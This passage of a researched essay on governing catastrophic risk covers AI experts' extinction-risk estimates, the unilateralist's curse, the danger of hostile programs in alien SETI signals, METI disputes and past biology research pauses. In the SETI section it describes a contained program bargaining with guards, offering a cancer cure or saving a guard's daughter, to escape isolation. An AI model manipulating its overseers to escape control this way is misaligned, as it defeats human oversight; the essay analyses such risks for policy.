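Kent admitted that this might be too strict, since research also has benefits. But he rejected the argument that a new risk is acceptable if a natural one is larger. Some physicists had compared the collider's risk with that of an asteroid strike, and Fouchier similarly argued that the next flu pandemic was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Kent replied that everyone will die of something, but that this doesn't excuse an industry that kills 10,000 people a year who never agreed to the risk.

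### Estimates of the danger from AI

AI researchers can offer only personal judgements of the risk, because they have no accident record or agreed method for estimating it. In a survey that AI Impacts described in 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5 to 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, gave 10 to 20 percent, while two self-described AI optimists put the risk of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent. The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a powerful AI built with current techniques would almost certainly kill everyone. In September 2025, Dario Amodei told an Axios conference that he saw a 25 percent chance of AI going very badly, the top of the range he had given two years earlier.

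Even 5 percent is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit. The comparison is rough, because Compton was talking about a single test, and some of the AI figures include disasters that would leave people alive. But neither difference is large enough to bring the AI figures close to his.

Few people have said how high a risk from AI they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that his own limit might be as high as 2 percent if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. AI Impacts calculates that a 2 percent risk would mean about 160 million expected deaths.

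These forecasts also don't measure how much risk any one lab adds. Amodei's 25 percent covers everything that might go wrong with AI, whichever company causes it. A lab leader can therefore give a high figure, and seem frank, without saying how much their own lab contributes to it.

### Why the most optimistic person tends to decide

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a problem that arises when any one of several people can go ahead with a project alone. The person who most overestimates the project's value tends to make the decision for everyone. This can happen even if they are all honest, careful and well informed.

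Suppose a project would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Five laboratories estimate its value independently. Their estimates are right on average, but each has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than one standard deviation in the optimistic direction. Each laboratory has about a 16 percent chance of making such an error.

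Each laboratory therefore has an 84 percent chance of correctly holding back. The chance that all five do so is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 percent. So there is a 58 percent chance that at least one goes ahead, although each is usually right. With ten laboratories, the chance rises to 83 percent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed several remedies. People in this position can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They can also lower their estimates, since they may be too optimistic if other competent people have held back. Or they can defer to the group, for instance by voting. In the example above, requiring three of the five laboratories to agree would reduce the chance of a bad decision from 58 percent to about 3 percent.

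Giving every laboratory a veto would create the opposite problem. If the project were worth +1 instead of −1, there would be a 58 percent chance that at least one laboratory would wrongly block it. Some virologists think regulators have already made this mistake with useful flu research.

The unilateralist's curse is strongest when one actor is enough to cause the harm, as with a pathogen that escapes from a single laboratory or a message sent to extraterrestrials. It is weaker for a new AI company that joins several others, because the others could build the technology without it. But it still gives founders a reason to doubt themselves. Many people who shared their fears about AI chose not to build it, and the founders should ask whether they knew something those people didn't or were just more optimistic.

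In practice, experts' estimates of the risk aren't independent. If the experts all rely on the same incomplete accident records, they may all make the same mistake, and a vote won't correct it.

### People with a stake in the answer

The curse arises from random errors, but money and careers can push estimates one way. Fouchier declared that NIH and the European Union funded his research on flu transmission, and that he was an inventor on a related patent. He was also judging the safety of his own laboratory. None of this makes his calculation wrong, and he knew the laboratory's procedures better than his critics did. But where he had no data, he had to choose the numbers, and those choices made a 100,000-fold difference to the result.

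His critics weren't neutral either. Lipsitch had already argued publicly against the experiments, so a low estimate would have embarrassed him. But he and Inglesby published a wide range of estimates and asked other people to produce the official figure.

Self-selection can bias an estimate even when nobody has a financial interest. Scientists who think an experiment is too dangerous don't usually build a career on it, so the people with the most practical knowledge tend to have already decided that the risk is acceptable. Gryphon, for example, interviewed only researchers about laboratory procedures, because nobody else knew the answers. In AI the selection works in both directions. People who consider the danger exaggerated may join a company to build products, and people who find it alarming may join the same company to work on safety, so neither group is a random sample of informed opinion.

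An independent assessor can use what insiders know without letting them decide which assumptions are reasonable or how much risk is acceptable. To do this, the assessor has to publish the assumptions so that others can challenge them. In January 2026 GAO called on the US health department to tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of this research.

The Brookhaven collider shows what can happen without that separation. According to Kent, the laboratory consulted physicists who, in their first report, called a one-in-10,000 bound on the risk of destroying the Earth "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew that language after Kent criticised it, and tightened the bound tenfold. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version of the report. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to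 that version in April 2003.

Kent wanted society to agree on limits for catastrophic risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to debate whether it met those limits. Scientists would then have to show well in advance that their work was safe enough, and couldn't estimate the risk first and declare it acceptable afterwards.

This would be hard to apply to AI, because nobody can yet show that the risk from a new model is below one in a million, or even one in a hundred. But Kent's rule for upper bounds still applies. A lab that can't rule out a 5 percent chance of catastrophe should have to treat the chance as 5 percent when it defends going ahead to people who won't profit from the decision.

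## Searching for alien signals and the rules searchers wrote for themselves

SETI researchers have even less evidence about the risk of their work than AI researchers do, because nobody has ever confirmed a signal from another civilisation. A few scientists and writers on catastrophic risk doubt the usual assumption that listening is safe, and their argument has four steps:

1. A telescope picks up a message from an alien civilisation.
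2. The message contains a computer program or the design for a machine.
3. The discoverers publish it.
4. Someone runs the program or builds the machine, and it turns out to be hostile.

The aliens would never have to leave home, because people on Earth would do the last two steps for them.

### How a message could do harm

Richard Carrigan, a physicist at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory, raised the danger in *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004) and again in a paper two years later, summarised in Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006). Carrigan argued that a civilisation could send huge amounts of information at the speed of light using few resources, and that a message could easily be too long for anyone to work out what its senders intended. He wanted researchers to consider decontaminating signals.

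In *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, Turchin describes how an attack might work. A bright beacon draws astronomers' attention to a weaker signal nearby. That signal starts with simple pictures, sent line by line like early television, that define symbols for electronic parts. The senders then use those symbols to describe the design of a very simple computer, and follow it with a program. Nobody would have to build the computer, because any modern one could simulate it.

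The senders would also need to persuade people to run the program. Turchin suggests that they might offer cures for disease, power over rivals, protection from an enemy or access to a galactic network. Even governments that distrusted the offer might fear that another government would accept it first. Turchin thinks that if tens of thousands of people had a copy, someone would run it out of curiosity. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, since anyone with a computer could make the decision.

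A useful program might take a long time to arrive. Turchin suggests a rate of 100 bits a second, which would carry about 0.4 gigabytes in a year. That is eight times Carrigan's estimate of the information in the human genome. But an AI model with two billion 16-bit parameters would take ten years to arrive at that rate. Carrigan assumed a link a thousand times faster, which could deliver the same model in four days.

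Researchers could study the program on an isolated computer as a precaution, but Hippke and Learned (2018) argue in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* that no isolation is certain to hold. They imagine a computer on the moon with bombs attached, so that researchers can destroy it at any time. The researchers would learn little without talking to the program, and once they did, it could bargain with them. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for slightly more computing power, or promise to save a guard's dying daughter. Hippke and Learned conclude that if the program has some chance of escaping in every period, it will eventually get out.

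This conclusion assumes that people keep the program running indefinitely. A 1 percent chance of escape each year adds up to 63 percent over a century but only 5 percent over five years, after which the researchers could delete the program. But people who had just received a cure for cancer might not want to delete it. Hippke and Learned themselves "strongly encourage" people to read any message that arrives, because they consider the risk very small and the possible benefit very large.

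Turchin is more pessimistic, partly because hostile messages might outnumber friendly ones. A self-copying program would use most of a conquered civilisation's energy to broadcast, while humanity spends perhaps a hundred-millionth of its resources on sending messages. Turchin therefore estimates that one infected civilisation would produce as many signals as ten million healthy ones. But the estimate assumes that such attacks succeed often enough to spread, which the sceptics doubt.

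### Whether alien code would work on Earth

Many programmers objected to Carrigan's idea on the grounds that alien code would not run on our computers. In *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, Leech calculated the odds for a virus that takes over a computer as soon as the computer records it. The aliens would have to guess how the receiving software arranges its memory, which Leech put at one chance in 10<sup>17</sup>. They would also have to guess about 800 bytes of working code for a processor they had never seen. Leech's final figure was one chance in 10<sup>2,008</sup> per attempt. Correcting an arithmetic error gives about one in 10<sup>1,935</sup>, which is still negligible.

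Leech's calculation rules out a virus, but not a program that people choose to run. A commenter on the Centauri Dreams article pointed out that a virus has to exploit weaknesses in a particular system, whereas a Trojan horse can come with a description of the computer it needs. The commenter added that a signal that worked as a virus would be strong evidence that it came from Earth.

People would still have to understand the description. *Beyond the Beacon* (Garrett, 2026) describes a project that released a simulated alien message for the public to decode. Thousands of people took part and extracted the signal within days, but it took another year to decode the picture inside it, a diagram of amino acids. Humans wrote that message, and aliens would share far less with us, though they could include a much longer tutorial.

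AI might speed up the decoding of an alien message. But Garrett, who chairs the International Academy of Astronautics' SETI committee, warns that a system trained only on human languages, mathematics and images could produce a fluent but wrong translation. Even a friendly message could then cause harm, because people might act on instructions that nobody had sent.

### Whether aliens would arrive before their messages

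In 2022 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett considered another reply, that aliens capable of such an attack would probably have reached us already. He relied on a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues, in which some civilisations spread and transform the space they occupy.

Suppose a civilisation starts to expand and to broadcast at the same time. Its signals travel at the speed of light, *c*, and its colonists at a lower speed, *v*. After a time *t*, the signals fill a sphere of radius *ct* and the colonies fill a sphere of radius *vt*. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the colonies occupy a fraction (*v*/*c*)³ of the space the signals have reached.

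| Speed of expansion, as a share of light speed | Already colonised | Reached by signals only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 3.0% |

A planet can receive a message before the colonists arrive only if it lies in the outer shell, whose size is shown in the last column. (Barnett mistakenly gave 28.1 percent for the third row.) Barnett cited calculations that fusion rockets could reach 80 percent of light speed and that probes using electromagnetic launchers could reach 99 percent. If probes can reach 99 percent, the shell is thin and Earth is unlikely to be in it.

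Even a thin shell would leave plenty of time for an attack. If aliens 100 million light years away expanded at 99 percent of light speed, their signals would reach us about a million years before they did. Fast expansion makes it unlikely that Earth is in the shell, and so in danger from a message, but it would not protect Earth if it were there.

Astronomers have also seen no sign of such civilisations, and aliens who wanted our attention could probably have got it by now. Barnett suggested that they might hide their message from anyone without the computers to run it. If people had received such a program in 1932, when Karl Jansky discovered radio waves from space, they would have had decades to study it before they could run it. Barnett conceded that this suggestion might look like a way to rescue the theory from the evidence.

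He thought there was a 99 percent chance that at least one of the counterarguments made the risk minimal. If they all failed, he put the chance that SETI would directly cause human extinction within 1,000 years at 10 to 20 percent. Multiplying that range by the 1 percent chance that they all fail gives 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

Barnett called the estimate "highly non-robust". It depends heavily on the 1 percent, and someone 99.99 percent sure of the counterarguments would get a figure a hundred times lower. Barnett's estimate, spread evenly over 1,000 years, comes to one or two chances in a million per year. That is close to the three in a million that Arthur Compton reportedly would have tolerated for the atomic bomb, although Compton's limit applied to a single event.

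Barnett estimated the risk from all listening, not the risk added by one funder. Stopping SETI would not remove all of that risk, because an astronomer studying something natural might record a dangerous signal first. But one funder can greatly increase the amount of searching. Gertz (2017) wrote that the whole field had rarely employed the equivalent of more than twenty full-time scientists and engineers, and that after Breakthrough Listen began, the field did more searching in a day than it had previously done in a year.

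### What the academy asks discoverers to do

Searchers have some control over what they publish, though none over what aliens send. The International Academy of Astronautics, an independent association of space specialists, adopted a declaration of principles for searchers in 1989, shortened it in 2010 and updated it in June 2026. All three versions favour openness and include a request not to reply to a signal before international consultation.

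Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), discoverers should first ask others to verify a signal, and need not disclose the verification work until they have confirmed the discovery. They should then promptly tell the public, other scientists and the UN secretary-general. Their report should include the underlying data and "any detected information content". They should store the data in at least two places and make it accessible to other researchers.

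The declaration contains no rule about quarantining a message and no warning against running a program found in one. It recommends "precautionary protocols" in a passage about protecting the evidence, but doesn't define them. Garrett, interviewed by Cooper (2026) in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, called the worry about dangerous messages "legitimate". He said the new text doesn't expressly address the risk, though its advice on handling data safely might reduce it indirectly.

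The rule on replies is clearer. Nobody should send one until governments and others have consulted through the UN and similar bodies. But the rule leaves the procedure for those consultations to a later agreement.

There is no penalty for ignoring the declaration. "We can't enforce anything", Garrett told Cooper (2025), in *New SETI Protocols*. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) explain in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that the drafting group decided not to ask organisations to sign the declaration, and to treat it instead as the shared responsibility of everyone in the field.

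Barnett thought the 2010 version was too open. He wanted someone to review candidate signals before release, so that a malicious one couldn't become public immediately. Turchin wanted much stricter rules.

| | 2026 declaration | Barnett | Turchin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the content | Yes, after confirmation | Only after a safety review | Not in full |
| Sharing the source's location | Yes | No specific proposal | Only with a small trusted group |
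| Running a program from the message | No rule | No specific proposal | Forbidden |
| Continuing to search | Yes | Yes | Postpone until humanity has its own superhuman AI, or concentrate the work in one centre |

Secrecy would be hard to maintain. In 1997, the SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, picked up a signal that reached the press within 24 hours, before astronomers traced it to a spacecraft observing the sun (Cooper, 2025). Breakthrough Listen's best-known candidate, which seemed to come from the nearest star to the sun, also leaked before peer review. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) describes how the team eventually found similar signals while the telescope was pointing elsewhere, which showed that the source was human.

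A reviewer who withheld only the message's content would achieve little, because anyone who knew where to point a suitable telescope could record it again. Turchin thinks a private dish one to three metres across might be enough for a strong signal. The reviewer would therefore have to keep the location secret too, but other observatories need the location to verify the signal.

Secrecy could also help a government or company keep a valuable message to itself. Garrett notes that some large companies have the computing power, the AI and even the receivers to pursue a signal alone, with no obligation to disclose what they find. He argues that the practical problem is recognising and managing the discovery that a signal contains information, rather than controlling access to the data.

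A brief safety review would still be worthwhile. Discoverers can already stay quiet while they verify a signal, and specialists could use that time to look for code or instructions and prepare a public warning. They might miss a well-disguised program, and they couldn't stop a government determined to run one. But astronomers would at least have considered the danger before releasing the content.

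Breakthrough Listen makes vast amounts of its data available to scientists worldwide. MacMahon and Czech describe public release as a requirement that shaped the project's design. The team preserves all its processed data and about a petabyte a year of selected raw recordings. Processed data can reveal that a signal exists but may be too coarse for anyone to recover a complex message, so routine releases are probably less dangerous than they seem. The risk would rise after a discovery, when telescopes around the world started recording the source in detail.

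### Messages sent without permission

The 2026 declaration covers replies to a confirmed signal, but a footnote excludes METI, which means sending messages before any signal has arrived. The academy's SETI committee once planned a second protocol on transmissions, but Cooper reports that disagreements over it threatened to split the field. According to Nautilus, the committee met in Valencia in 2006 and passed a resolution that allowed people to transmit without international consultation. Two leading members, Michael Michaud and John Billingham, resigned. Garrett still considers METI "a bit of a hot potato" and is wary of reopening the argument.

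METI's opponents tried again in February 2015 with a call for a worldwide discussion, which Elon Musk signed. They argued that nobody can know whether aliens would be friendly, and that a message affects everyone on Earth. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* reports the debate that followed at a scientific conference in California. David Brin, a science fiction author who had also signed the call, said he couldn't understand why anyone would oppose a discussion that half a billion people might watch.

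Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute replied that it was too late to hide. At 100 light years, our radio and television signals are between a hundred and a million times too weak for instruments like ours to detect. But Shostak estimated that our instruments become about a hundred times more sensitive each century. At that rate, a civilisation one to three centuries ahead of us could already detect our signals. Brin disagreed, saying that the signals are far too weak to detect at such distances. Even if Shostak is right, a deliberate message is most useful when it reaches someone who would otherwise have missed us, which is also when it adds most to the risk.

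More research may not settle whether contact would be good or bad. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) discusses an earlier argument that nobody can tell until contact happens. If that is right, a moratorium on sending messages until scientists resolve the risk might never end, while a policy of sending them until someone proves them dangerous might allow the harm it was supposed to prevent.

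According to the SETI League, the SETI Institute rejected a proposal from Shostak and his colleague Douglas Vakoch to start transmitting to nearby stars. Vakoch then founded METI International to do it. In 2017 the new group helped send music and a scientific tutorial to a planet orbiting the star GJ 273, about 12 light years away. *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (2022) treats the message as largely symbolic, because any aliens there would be unlikely to receive and decode it.

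*Speaking Out to Outer Space* counts only 14 systematic messages between 1962 and 2018. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) confirms that no policy yet guides or limits them. John Gertz has proposed criminal penalties for unauthorised transmissions, but *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) rejects them as unworkable and notes that nobody has a mandate to impose them.

In the programme for the National Space Society's *METI International Special* (2017), the historian Steven Dick wrote that supporters and opponents of transmitting both wanted consultation first. They disagreed about who had to take part.

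Breakthrough Initiatives' *Message* describes Breakthrough Listen's sister project, Breakthrough Message, as a competition, with $1 million in prizes, to write a message on behalf of humanity. The organisers have no plan to send the entries and pledge not to transmit anything before a wide-ranging debate "at high levels of science and politics". They announced the project in 2015, and their website still says that details of the competition will come soon. The pledge is sensible, but it binds only the people who made it, and others have transmitted since.

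### Changing the rules without paying for the search

Searchers don't sell alien signals, so they had little money to lose by accepting strict rules and less reason to resist them. But governments also had little reason to regulate, because little money was at stake and no search is known to have harmed anyone. The field produced only voluntary rules, and researchers couldn't agree on even a voluntary rule for METI, the subject on which they disagreed most.

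The low stakes make it easier for outsiders to seek influence. When the drafting group consulted the committee's members on the new declaration in spring 2025, about 15 percent responded. That August it invited comments from more than 350 people, including space lawyers and social scientists, and Garrett and colleagues report that it received 30 responses. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) said in its press release that the process had "involved more than 350 SETI researchers and practitioners". A few well-argued submissions about dangerous messages would have been a noticeable share of the replies.

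Outsiders might not be entirely welcome, since Garrett told Cooper that one reason for the update was to stop people who don't do SETI from telling searchers how to behave. But the academy plans to add guidelines to the declaration, and in October 2026 Garrett proposed that one should cover signals containing recoverable information. Barnett had suggested four years earlier that a careful academic paper on dangerous signals might persuade the field to change its policy. Someone who fears a dangerous signal could write that paper or help draft the guideline, whereas paying for a bigger search would make receiving one more likely.

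## What research pauses stopped in biology

Biologists have paused research that was feared several times since 1974, whereas SETI researchers never agreed to halt the sending of messages. Biologists agreed to some of these pauses among themselves, and others happened because the US government withheld funding. It is harder to find out how much of the work they abandoned, how much they did later, and how much continued with other funding or in another country.

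A research pause can lead scientists to abandon an experiment, delay it or move it to another laboratory. Only abandoning it removes its risk for good. A delay helps if people use the time to find safer methods or write better rules. Moving the work can increase the risk if the new laboratory has weaker safety practices.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to AI Impacts, colleagues who feared that the bacteria might escape persuaded him to stop.

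Berg then chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on the risks. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to "voluntarily defer" certain experiments until an international conference could discuss them. These included experiments that might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and some that used DNA from animal viruses. The committee could not enforce the request. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, concludes that researchers complied, as far as anyone can know.

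Several things probably made it easy to comply. The technique was so new that few laboratories could use it, and the letter covered only some of its uses. The conference was seven months away. There were no products to sell yet, and Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. The request also came from people whose own research it would limit. Berg acknowledged at the time that scientists would have to postpone some worthwhile experiments and might have to abandon others.

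The conference met for three days in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and with host organisms less able to survive outside the laboratory. They asked researchers to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments, such as those using DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The guidelines began as a request, but NIH soon made them a condition of its funding.

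Over the following decades, recombinant DNA work proved mostly safe, and officials relaxed many of the restrictions. In 2007 Berg said that the scientists had "overestimated the risks" but had been right to be cautious when they had no data. In 2015, however, he recalled that committee members had thought there was probably little or no risk, though nobody could say it was zero. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

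The pause delayed most of the experiments by several months. It can't be credited with preventing a disaster, because the danger turned out to be small. But nobody knew that in 1974, and the scientists stopped before anyone was hurt.

Critics have focused on who attended the meeting. Sundaram counts about 150 molecular biologists, a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. The agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy, and the historian Charles Weiner objected that the organisers had treated a broad ethical question as a technical problem with a technical solution. Sundaram also asks whether the scientists acted so visibly to head off stricter regulation. They may have, but the experiments still stopped. The greater worry is that this motive may have kept some subjects off the agenda.

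In 2017, AI researchers held a conference at Asilomar, where biologists had earlier met to decide when to lift a research pause that was already in force. The AI conference produced 23 principles for developing AI safely, but there was no pause on AI research at the time.

### Bird flu, 2012 to 2013

On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might produce highly pathogenic H5N1 strains better able to spread through the air between mammals. They wanted time to explain the research's benefits and safety measures, and to let governments review their rules. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished the two experiments that caused the alarm, and both papers came out during the pause.

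A World Health Organization meeting that February recommended extending the pause until the relevant authorities had clarified the conditions for further research, and the researchers agreed. The end of the pause now depended on governments, but the researchers still decided when governments had met the condition. By October, Fouchier and colleagues were arguing that some countries had met it and that it was unreasonable to wait for the rest. They added that scientists should not restart in a country that had yet to decide.

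The pause ended on 23 January 2013, after just over a year. By then Canada had decided that any H5N1 virus able to spread efficiently between people belonged in level 4 laboratories, the highest level of containment. The Netherlands had changed much less. Its advisory commission on genetic modification had reviewed the conditions in Fouchier's original permit, which required an enhanced form of level 3, and found them still appropriate.

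CIDRAP reported that Japan and the United States were still not ready for the research to resume. Kawaoka said that his work would stay on hold until US agencies finished their guidelines, while Fouchier could proceed with other funding. The US government released new rules on 21 February, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Ending their voluntary pause therefore did not let researchers resume work that depended on US money.

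There is no public count of the experiments that the pause delayed, and no sign that anyone abandoned one because of it. If anything, the researchers returned with more to do. Fouchier and colleagues had already listed further studies they wanted to run, including tests in other species and a search for other genetic changes that would help the virus adapt to mammals. At the press briefing that ended the pause, Fouchier said scientists were also keen to study strains from Egypt and China.

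*Nature*'s editorial credited the year with bringing closer scrutiny of the claimed health benefits and better explanations of the safety precautions. But the people who had promised to stop were also the people who most wanted to continue, and nothing in the agreement could prevent them from resuming once they judged that they had explained enough.

### The US funding pause, 2014 to 2017

The United States government imposed the next pause on 17 October 2014, when it stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome). NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* gives a series of accidents in the government's own laboratories as the reason for reconsidering the risks and benefits.

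The announcement, published by HHS, the US health department, covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make these viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause was binding only for new government funding and would last until the government adopted a new policy. Instrument Business Outlook reported that the government encouraged other researchers to pause voluntarily, whether or not it already funded them.

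Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that 21 projects were paused. NIH later exempted ten of them, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, which cites Francis Collins, then NIH's director. The 11 that remained paused were eight influenza studies and three MERS studies, according to Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses*.

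Little is known about what the halted researchers did instead. On the first day of the pause, Kawaoka told NPR by email that he planned to start no new projects and to consult NIH about those with experiments under way (NPR, *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research*, 2014). Nobody seems to have followed the 11 research teams afterwards to find out whether they switched to safer questions, found private money or waited.

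NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced the P3CO review. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) explicitly linked the two decisions. But funding did not resume automatically. Collins said the 11 studies were "probably obsolete" and that researchers who wanted to resume would probably have to reapply from the beginning.

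The pause permanently stopped at most those 11 of the projects NIH identified. The true number may be lower, because a project can become obsolete when someone else answers the question, possibly with an equally dangerous experiment, or when the researcher designs a new version.

The pause may also have missed work it should have covered. In May 2016 EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studied bat viruses, told NIH that its partners in Wuhan had created hybrid coronaviruses related to SARS. It proposed creating more and testing whether they could infect animals and human cells. NIH staff referred the plan to an internal committee that decided what counted as gain-of-function research, and the committee let it go ahead, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*.

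U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group that has long campaigned on this subject. NIH has defended the decision, saying that nobody could reasonably have expected these viruses to become more dangerous to people, and that they were too different from the virus behind COVID-19 to have been its source. Even so, the wording had a weakness, because whether the pause applied depended on what someone "reasonably anticipated", and the agency paying for the experiments made that judgement.

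### The suspension that began in 2025

President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 was much broader. It defined dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more harmful, helping it resist treatment and changing which species it can infect. It covered any infectious agent or toxin, but only if the research could have "significant societal consequences".

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 7 May, barred new applications for such work and warned researchers that suspensions were coming. On 18 June, a second *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that NIH would end its support for this research in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend support for the rest at least until a new policy took effect. NIH would not consider requests for exceptions, and it gave everyone it funded until 30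 June to check their own projects for any such research it had overlooked.

In July, NIH suspended about 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. It also cited a letter in which NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged a further 172 awards for possible suspension.

Tuberculosis research was an odd target. The disease kills more people than any other infectious disease, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so few experts expect a modified strain to start a pandemic. Treatment Action Group said that most of the suspended studies were investigating how the bacterium already resists drugs and evades the immune system. The American Society for Microbiology (2025), writing to NIH for 40 organisations, complained that the suspensions included experiments that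 tuberculosis researchers had performed safely for more than 40 years.

Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli added to the pause list nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had judged safe. NIH described the same events differently in a statement that OncoDaily reprinted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH said staff had identified every project that might fall under the order, then "inappropriately" removed some after making their own assessment. Memoli then restored the full list for a temporary pause, it said, and a final decision would come later.

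By that account, NIH deliberately stopped some work before deciding whether it was dangerous. There is a case for doing so when an accident could be catastrophic and a delay would do little harm, but the case is much weaker for research on a disease that kills more than a million people a year.

Critics of gain-of-function research objected instead that the list left out too much. Britschgi (2025) reported in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that it contained almost no virology. Richard Ebright, who had objected when the H5N1 pause ended, said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the new definition and should have been listed. He accused NIH's virology staff of having "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting them. The gaps don't prove that anyone left projects out on purpose. But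 if Ebright is right about the projects, the widest of these pauses stopped a lot of tuberculosis research and missed much of the work that had prompted calls for a pause.

The order gave the White House until 2 September 2025 to produce a permanent policy. The policy appeared in July 2026, almost 11 months late. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH before it let him go that August, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason for the delay. Because the suspension was to last until the new policy was in place, researchers who had lost their funding went without it for longer.

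NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended work on hold until agencies had issued detailed guidance and set up a new review body, both due by October and November. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news article, reported that the 40 projects were still suspended and that NIH had added at least a few more. Some of the suspended projects studied antibodies and did not work directly with a pathogen. NIH does not appear to have lifted the suspension since.

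### Scientists who gave up on mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium, and it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

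In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria and on funders not to pay for attempts. They thought success was at least a decade away. One of them, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped after studying the risks.

The mirror-life group asked people to abandon the goal of creating mirror life unless strong new evidence showed that it was safe. This went further than any of the earlier pauses. Berg's committee wanted to postpone experiments until scientists could do them safely, and the influenza researchers always intended to resume.

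The mirror-life researchers also had less to lose by stopping. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell, and the group did not ask them to stop. Influenza researchers had argued that their experiments were needed to prepare for a natural threat. That argument did not apply to mirror bacteria, which have no known natural route into existence, so a defence would be needed only if someone built one.

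The US policy of July 2026 reinforced the request by barring federal funding for work on mirror life. According to Huxiu, no government has yet banned such work by law, and some scientists consider a ban premature. The limit on permitted chemistry is also hard to set, because a mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery cells use to make proteins, could help chemists produce mirror drugs but would also bring a mirror cell much closer.

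Adamala's decision is evidence of restraint because she abandoned an existing research programme. The evidence for everyone else is thinner. Nobody has published a count of other projects that scientists dropped, and a promise not to do something is easy to keep when nobody can do it yet. It will be harder to keep if a laboratory gets close.

### Which pauses held, and why

| Pause | Who called it | Who could end it | How long it lasted | Work stopped | Work delayed | Work moved |
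|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists in the field | The same scientists, at a conference | 7 months | The most dangerous experiments, at least for some years | Most of the experiments covered | None known |
| H5N1 | Influenza researchers | The same researchers | 1 year | None known | Transmission studies; no count exists | None known, though work could restart sooner in some countries |
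| US funding pause | US government | US government | 3 years and 2 months | At most 11 of the 21 projects | Some of the 21; no breakdown exists | No data |
| 2025 suspension | US president, through NIH | US government | Since mid-2025 | Foreign projects that lost funding; number unknown | About 40 projects, then a few more | No data |
| Mirror life | Scientists, including some working towards it | No end date | Since December 2024 | At least one research programme | Not the aim | None known |

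The column for work that moved is nearly empty because funders count the projects they stop paying for but rarely track what the researchers do next. A virologist who loses a federal grant might find a private funder, or a colleague abroad might take up the question, and neither would necessarily appear in NIH's figures. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the work didn't move, especially for the two government pauses, which didn't require anyone outside the US funding system to stop.

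Five cases are also too few to separate one cause from another, and the voluntary pauses differed from the government ones in several ways. Some patterns are still plausible.

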